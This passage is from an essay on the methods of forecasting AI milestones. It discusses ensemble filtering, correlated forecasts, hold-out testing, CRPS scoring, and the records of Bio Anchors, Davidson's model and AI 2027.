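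But Kokotajlo co-wrote that scenario, so his fourth method isn't independent of his other guesses. If the methods have a correlation of 0.8, adding the fourth lowers the standard deviation only from 93% to 92% of a single method's. Using all four would justify narrowing a range of about three and a half years by three or four months. Kokotajlo narrowed his forecast only slightly.

The 0.8 is a guess, but a builder can estimate part of the correlation by drawing one set of values for the shared parameters, calculating the AC date by each method, and repeating this a few thousand times. The correlation between the dates shows how much the shared equations matter. It leaves out the influence of a shared author, and the best test of that is to have someone else set the parameters for one of the methods.

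The spread also depends on how the forecaster combines the methods. If three methods each have the same mean and a standard deviation of 18 months, a weighted mixture like the project's will too, so their agreement doesn't narrow the range. Only a separate judgement like Kokotajlo's narrows it.

Different people's forecasts can be correlated too. thezvi describes how many people revised their timelines after METR's report, and he worried that some had gone too far too fast. Forecasts that all moved because of one report are a poor check on whether that report was right.

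### Widening a range by hand

In December 2025, the AI Futures Model with Lifland's parameters put the median for AC in late 2030 and the 90th percentile in 2062. Lifland's published forecast had a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. His main reasons for the later dates, which he repeated in August, were unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He adjusted in the other direction for the period after AC, raising the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of AC from 43% to 60%, largely because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and production and of the wider economy.

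The case for such changes is that a model's spread includes only the uncertainties its builders put into it. When the AI Futures Project added training runs to its model in August 2026, it warned that there might be similar omissions it hadn't thought of yet. A forecaster who expects to find more omissions but publishes the raw output anyway claims more confidence than he has. Lifland could also point to the *AI 2027* model, which needed large corrections that moved its dates later, as he had suspected.

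However, readers can't check where the extra 23 years at the 90th percentile came from. A different forecaster with the same worries might have added five years or fifty. It is also unclear why unknown mistakes should mostly make the model too fast. By November 2026, Lifland had moved his median for SAR from about 2030 to 2027. If the new forecast is right, his December adjustment made his forecast less accurate, but this can't be confirmed because no AC has arrived yet. Unlike Lifland's adjustment, the judgement-based forecasts in Epoch AI's review gave earlier dates than the models. Their medians fell between 2039 and 2060, while the weighted combination of models had a median of 2089. Progress since then has favoured the earlier dates.

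Forecasters who allow for unknown mistakes should usually widen both ends of their range, unless they can name an omission that would shift the forecast in one direction, such as the data shortage Lifland mentions or the automation of chip research.

The adjustment is also easier to examine if the forecaster writes it as a mixture. Halstead could have reached his August figures, 60% for AC by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, by giving the model 80% of the weight and the rest to an alternative with a 20% chance of AC by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. Readers could then object to that alternative specifically if they found it too slow. When the next surprise comes, the forecaster can also use the 80% as the starting trust in the model and update it with Bayes' rule, instead of inventing a new adjustment each time.

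### How climate scientists narrowed a range

Climate scientists also adjust the output of their ensembles. In its 2013 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used judgement to widen the spread of its models' results, much as Lifland did. It took the range that covered 90% of the results for global warming late this century and judged that it had at least a 66% chance of containing the real figure.

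In the next generation of climate models, known as CMIP6, sensitivity (the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles) ranged from about 1.8°C to 5.6°C. Some of the most sensitive models simulated more warming in recent decades than scientists had observed, so the IPCC didn't use the models' raw range as its projection in its 2021 assessment. It combined the simulations with observed warming and a separate estimate of sensitivity based on physical processes, the temperature record and ancient climates. That estimate had a range of 2°C to 5°C with at least 90% probability. The resulting projections gave less weight to the hottest models.

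The IPCC had good grounds for a narrower range. Several groups independently maintain temperature records that go back more than a century, and the evidence from ancient climates doesn't depend on those records. Climate models also obey physical laws such as the conservation of energy, so their builders agree on much of the structure. But the models share code and assumptions, so dozens of them provide less evidence than the same number of independent models would.

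AI forecasters have much less evidence and theory to work with than climate scientists do. The November filter relied on about a year of faster growth at one company, measured on one family of benchmarks, and most of the supporting evidence is secret. No physical law determines how research taste speeds up progress. Past and future warming also have largely the same cause, whereas AI had automated hardly any AI research before 2025. A model can therefore match years of past AI progress and still be badly wrong about what happens once AI does most of the research.

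The two filters also removed opposite parts of their ensembles. Filtering by observed warming removed a minority of climate models at the hot end and kept most of the others. Filtering by METR's estimate removed more than 96% of the runs drawn from Kokotajlo's parameters, leaving only those at the fast end.

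## Testing whether the ensemble forecasts well

Every member that survives a filter matches the observation that the filter used, so the match isn't evidence that the ensemble can predict anything. To test whether it can, a forecaster has to compare the ensemble with data that had no influence on it.

### Why fitting the past is weaker evidence

A forecaster can keep changing a model until it fits. Suppose someone tries 20 sets of equations, none with any predictive value, and each has an independent 10% chance of matching last year's data by luck. The chance that at least one matches is 88%, compared with 10% if the forecaster had committed to a single set before seeing the data. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless the forecaster reports the failed attempts.

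Flexible curves cause a similar problem. Two curves that titotal fitted to METR's data both matched the past closely but disagreed completely about 2030, so a good fit is little reason to prefer one over the other. A correct prediction of new data is stronger evidence because the forecaster couldn't have adjusted the model to match that data.

### Holding out the latest period

Waiting for new data takes time, so forecasters often hide recent data from the model instead:

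1. Choose a cut-off date, such as the end of 2025.
2. Set the priors, fit the curves and run any filter using only data from before that date.
3. Forecast the next six months and measure the error.
4. Move the cut-off forward and repeat.

Statisticians call this expanding-window cross-validation. Its weakness is that the forecaster still remembers what happened. Someone who builds a model in late 2026 and withholds that year's data already knows that progress sped up, and will probably choose equations that allow it. Testing an old version of a model avoids this problem. For example, anyone can run the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model with its original parameters and compare its output with what happened in 2026.

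The length of the test matters too. The exponential and superexponential time horizon curves compared earlier stay close for a year and only later move far apart, so a six-month test can't show which is right. A three-year test could, but a forecaster would have to fit the curves to data from 2023 or earlier, when there were few systems to measure.

### Counting how often outcomes fall in the range

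If a forecaster gives 80% ranges for many quantities, about 80% of the outcomes should fall inside them. The share that falls inside is called coverage, and measuring it takes many outcomes. With only ten outcomes, a perfectly calibrated forecaster still has a 12% chance that six or fewer fall inside the ranges. A forecaster whose "80%" ranges contain only 60% of outcomes has a 17% chance that eight or more fall inside, which would make the forecaster look well calibrated.

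Those figures assume independent outcomes. Ten benchmark scores that rose because of the same training method are closer to one outcome than to ten. It also helps to record whether each miss was faster or slower than forecast. If nearly all the outcomes are faster than the median forecast, the ensemble is predicting progress that is too slow, even when its coverage is perfect.

Coverage is also easy to game. A forecaster could get exactly 80% by giving eight absurdly wide ranges and two absurdly narrow ones.

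### Scoring a whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) penalises both errors and needless width. For members x₁ to x_N with equal weights, and an outcome y, it is

CRPS = average of |xᵢ − y| − ½ × average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first average is the typical forecast error. The second is the typical gap between two members, taken over all ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. A lower score is better.

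Suppose three members predict that AI will pass some benchmark after 10, 12 and 14 months, and it happens after 13. The misses are 3, 1 and 1, with an average of 1.67. The gaps over all nine pairs add up to 16, so their average is 1.78 and half of that is 0.89. The score is 1.67 − 0.89, or about 0.8 months. Here it is alongside a wider ensemble and a single date:

| Forecast | Score if the outcome is 13 months | Score if the outcome is 20 months |
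|---|---|---|
| 10, 12 and 14 months | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| 4, 12 and 20 months | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| 12 months only | 1.0 | 8.0 |

The narrow ensemble scores best when the outcome is near the middle. When the outcome is 20 months, all three forecasts miss by an average of eight months, but the wide ensemble scores best because it allowed for a late date. The score is proper, meaning that forecasters can't expect to improve it by reporting a distribution they don't believe.

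Members of a filtered ensemble often have unequal weights, in which case both averages should be weighted. Forecasters should score the logarithm of a time horizon, because otherwise one large miss in hours outweighs all the earlier misses.

Milestones such as AC haven't arrived, so they have no observed date y. They can still be partly scored, because the CRPS is also the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative probability and the truth (0 before the event, 1 after it), added up over time, and the part up to today is already known. A forecaster who gave AC a 50% chance of having arrived throughout a year in which it didn't arrive loses 0.5² × 12 = 3 months. One who gave 10% loses 0.12 months. Until the event happens, this partial score can only penalise forecasts for being too early, so a forecast that is decades too late may still score well.

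### Eight curves on four measures of capability

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran the largest published hold-out comparison of this kind for AI trends. It tested eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date, on four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

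Each test began with at least four or five data points for every curve. Epoch AI fitted the curves, measured their errors over the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process.

On the first three measures, progress had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023. The best curve overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (systems that work through a problem in steps before answering) and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

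The low error of the paired lines partly reflects hindsight, so it overstates how well anyone could have forecast at the time. A forecaster in early 2024 had no reason to fit a separate line to reasoning models, because the first ones came out later that year. The finding of acceleration doesn't depend on the paired lines, though, since several smooth accelerating curves did nearly as well.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. It gives AI systems five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers haven't concentrated on in training. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in the trend. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Applying their growth rate to all of AI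 research in an ensemble means assuming that less checkable work has sped up just as much.

Epoch AI also sensibly avoided choosing a single best curve. It removed one observation at a time, or a block of 10% of the days in its daily data, and kept any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. In effect, this filters structures with a stated tolerance. Several curves remained for each measure, so Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't give a precise growth rate. A builder should include all the remaining curves in the ensemble, because their forecasts for 2030 differ even though their six-month errors are similar.

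### Six ways to forecast a benchmark

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compared six methods of predicting benchmark scores from either a system's training compute or its release date. Some methods predicted the score directly with an S-shaped curve. Others first predicted a general measure of capability, either the system's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, or PC-1, a single number that summarises results on many benchmarks.

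They tested the methods on 38 systems, which they sorted by date into four groups. They fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The typical errors for the best systems of their time, in percentage points, were:

| Step in between | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
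| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave better forecasts than compute in both two-step methods. This result may not hold for effective compute, because the test's compute figures left out algorithmic improvements, while release date reflects both better algorithms and more compute. The comparison also used few data points, since each group contained only a few leading systems.

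When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all systems, not just the leading ones, release date was the worst predictor, with a typical error of 14.6 points compared with 10.2 for compute. Developers release weak systems all the time, so a system's release date is a poor guide to its score. A test should therefore use the same kind of system that the ensemble forecasts.

For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Chatbot Arena ratings from dates and then scores from ratings, because ratings were available for nearly all leading systems. They predicted that the best AI agents would score 87% in January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, though their introduction gives 85%. Anthropic had reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was about six points too high, which is within the method's typical error. They had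 worried that their forecasts would be too low, because their method ignores the gains from letting a system compute for longer on each problem.

They set the curve's upper limit at 100%, the score they assumed a perfect system would get, which now looks too high. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that AI systems often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a system that solved every problem correctly might score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading systems had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise scores without any gain in ability.

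Their other forecast, 54%, was for agents with a simple setup of three tools and at most 50 messages. Testing it properly requires running newer systems with the same setup, because the forecast doesn't cover better-tuned agents.

### The record of Bio Anchors and Davidson's model

Nobody can score the AGI dates from these models yet, but several of their inputs can now be measured. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson were both close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper, which was hard because it meant predicting much of the present boom in data centres. Neither accounted for training runs getting longer, and both assumed algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, when the actual rate was 200%.

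Cotra's main source for that input found that the compute needed to match an older image-recognition system halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She used a lower rate because she expected slower progress on a task that researchers couldn't optimise directly, and noted that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment. Measured in orders of magnitude, her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap between her figure and the later one. Most of the rest comes from the choice of task. Later research found that the apparent rate can vary tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and hard ones.

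How much of the error in the dates comes from algorithmic progress? Davidson's model had effective compute growing about 2.5x a year, and the later estimates give 10.7x, made up of 3.6x from compute and 3x from algorithms. Suppose growth is constant and AGI is eight orders of magnitude away, which is an invented distance:

| Growth rates used | Effective compute per year | Years to AGI |
|---|---|---|
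| Original | 2.5x | 20.1 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 5.8x | 10.5 |
| Only compute corrected | 4.7x | 11.9 |
| Both corrected | 10.7x | 7.8 |

Correcting both algorithms and compute removes 12.3 years from the wait. If the forecaster corrects algorithms first, that correction accounts for 9.6 of those years, or 78%. If the forecaster corrects compute first, the algorithm correction accounts for only 4.2 years, or about a third. The share depends on the order because the wait is a distance divided by a rate. Changing the distance would not change either share.

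Growth rates don't explain all of the change in the forecast either. Astral Codex Ten uses John Crox's 2025 check of Davidson's model. Crox found that updating the growth rates moved the date for full automation from about 2040 to late 2034, and that lowering the compute requirement then moved it to late 2028. If growth rates explain about half of the shift, algorithmic progress explains between a sixth and two fifths of it. The half that comes from the compute requirement is much less secure, because Crox based the lower requirement on a judgement that the AI of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

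All these shares measure the distance between old forecasts and newer ones. If AGI arrives in 2045, Davidson's sampled median of 2043 will have been nearly right, despite a badly wrong input.

### The record of AI 2027

*AI 2027* has graded its scenario twice. In February 2026, it estimated that quantitative progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The category averages were meant to keep compute, the subject of seven predictions, from counting for nearly half of the result.

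By August, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from changes in scoring, because the new version dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025. Regrading the February list with August data would have separated real progress from these changes.

Two measures were far behind:

- **Public salience**, meaning how much attention the public pays to AI, was the biggest error. The survey that the team had chosen showed no movement at all. The team thinks AI is much more prominent than a year ago and wonders whether it should have picked a different measure. It may be right, but a forecaster who replaces a measure after a miss should keep reporting the old one.
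- **AI software R&D uplift**, meaning how much AI speeds up AI development, scored only 17% in February. This is partly because the team now thinks AI was helping less in early 2025 than the scenario assumed. By its later estimates, uplift at the end of 2025 was about where the story had it at the start. A low starting point and slow growth both reduce this score, but they have different consequences for the date of AC, so the team should grade the level and the growth rate separately.

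The leading AI company's valuation had also lagged, at 44% in February, but Lifland judged some months later that it was about on schedule.

The scenario's predictions about events also had a mixed record. In the scenario, Chinese AI is about six months behind the best American systems in mid-2026, and the AI Futures Project cites an estimate of seven months for the actual gap. But unlike in the scenario, the Chinese government hasn't merged the country's AI projects. American companies also haven't reached the level of security the scenario describes.

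A pace of 70% to 90% doesn't count against the forecasters' distribution, since they expected reality to be slower than the story about four times in five. It isn't strong support either, since many slower models would also have led them to expect a pace below 100%. The scenario could be used as a test only if its authors had said in 2025 what range of paces they expected.

### Few models and little outside checking

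In a RAND review, Sarma and colleagues argue that AGI forecasters lack ways to test their forecasts. Single teams or individuals produce most of the influential models, and other researchers haven't systematically reproduced the results or looked for coding errors. Forecasters can build a track record on short-term, well-defined questions, but success on those may not carry over to AGI. The review also cites an older analysis of 95 AI predictions, which found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past forecasts that had already failed.

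The complaint about outside checking is fair for Bio Anchors and Davidson's model. It is less fair for *AI 2027*, whose timelines model changed a lot after titotal and Peter Johnson examined it. They did this on their own initiative, which is the best argument for the review's proposal to fund such work.

Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends and investment as robust signals and specific dates as weak ones. They also rate the shift towards earlier dates highly, because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models. But they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. If the same few model releases persuaded everyone, agreement about the direction is weaker evidence than the rating implies.

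Costa set out to forecast AI milestones, decided that the public data couldn't support the forecast, and published an audit of the data instead. Benchmarks change scale between versions, and most of the measurements in the audit came from METR. Costa calculates that the measurements are spread so unevenly across sources that they are equivalent to data from fewer than two equally represented sources. A forecaster who checks coverage on 50 of these measurements therefore has far fewer than 50 independent tests.

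The records of compute and capability also barely overlap. None of the 35 open-weight systems in the audit has a METR time horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026, have no estimate of training compute. The gaps depend on what each company chooses to disclose, so they aren't random. Without better disclosure, nobody can run a hold-out test of the relation between compute and time horizon on the newest systems.

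A change of benchmark can also spoil a hold-out test. If a model fitted to the old version of METR's measurements correctly predicts four doublings, the new version will show about 4.8, and the model will seem to have underestimated progress. Forecasters can correct for this only if enough systems have scores on both versions. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change in scale between METR's versions would take about 31 systems, but only seven were available. The audit is a single-author preprint covering a selected sample of systems, so its percentages describe only that sample. The missing compute figures are still a problem for any outside forecaster.

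### The answer that nobody has a better model

Modelers can reply that no better-validated model exists. The AI Futures Project calls steady growth in (uplift − 1) the best simple model for predicting AC, and Lifland considers the full AI Futures Model much better tested than the one behind *AI 2027*. A planner who rejects all such models still has to assume something about the future, and intuitions and surveys about AGI haven't been validated either.

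This is a good reason to use the models, but it doesn't justify a narrow range. The best available model may still be badly wrong, as Bio Anchors was about algorithmic progress. The reply also applies only to AGI dates. On shorter questions there are rivals to test against, and the cheapest is a straight line through recent data. A forecaster can compare the two with a skill score:

skill = 1 − (CRPS of the model / CRPS of the straight line)

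If the model averages 0.8 and the line averages 1.0, the skill is 20%. If the skill is zero or negative, the extra equations haven't improved the forecast over that period. They may still matter later, when AI does more of the research, but the case for them then rests on argument rather than a forecasting record.

### What to publish with an ensemble

Readers can check very little of this unless the forecaster discloses how the ensemble came about. Costa asks forecasters to state the benchmark version, the source of each observation and a testing procedure that they fix in advance. For a filtered ensemble, the minimum is:

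- **Prior ranges.** Give the distribution and date for every parameter, any correlations, and the weight on each structure. Say which values are measurements and which are judgements.
- **Data used.** List the observations behind the priors, the calibration and the filter separately, so that readers can see what remains for a test.
- **Tolerance.** State how far a member could miss and still survive, why, and how the result changes with a different limit.
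- **Share retained.** Report the number of members before and after each condition, or the effective sample size if the members have weights. A filter that keeps 3% is a warning about the model as well as a result.
- **Results before and after filtering.** Show the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of both, without any adjustment by hand, and then any adjusted forecast next to them.
- **The observation that would refute it.** Name a measurement, a date and a threshold, along with the probability that the ensemble gives to crossing it.

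The last item takes only a short calculation. Suppose coding uplift is 2x in August 2026, and (uplift − 1) has a lognormal doubling time with a median of 5 months and an 80% range of 2.5 to 10. The median forecast for June 2027 is then 5x. An uplift below 2.5x would require a doubling time longer than about 17 months, which has a probability of about 1% in the ensemble. The forecaster can therefore state in advance that an uplift below 2.5x in June 2027, measured by the same survey with the same kind of respondents, would mean the model has failed and needs different equations or priors rather than another filter.
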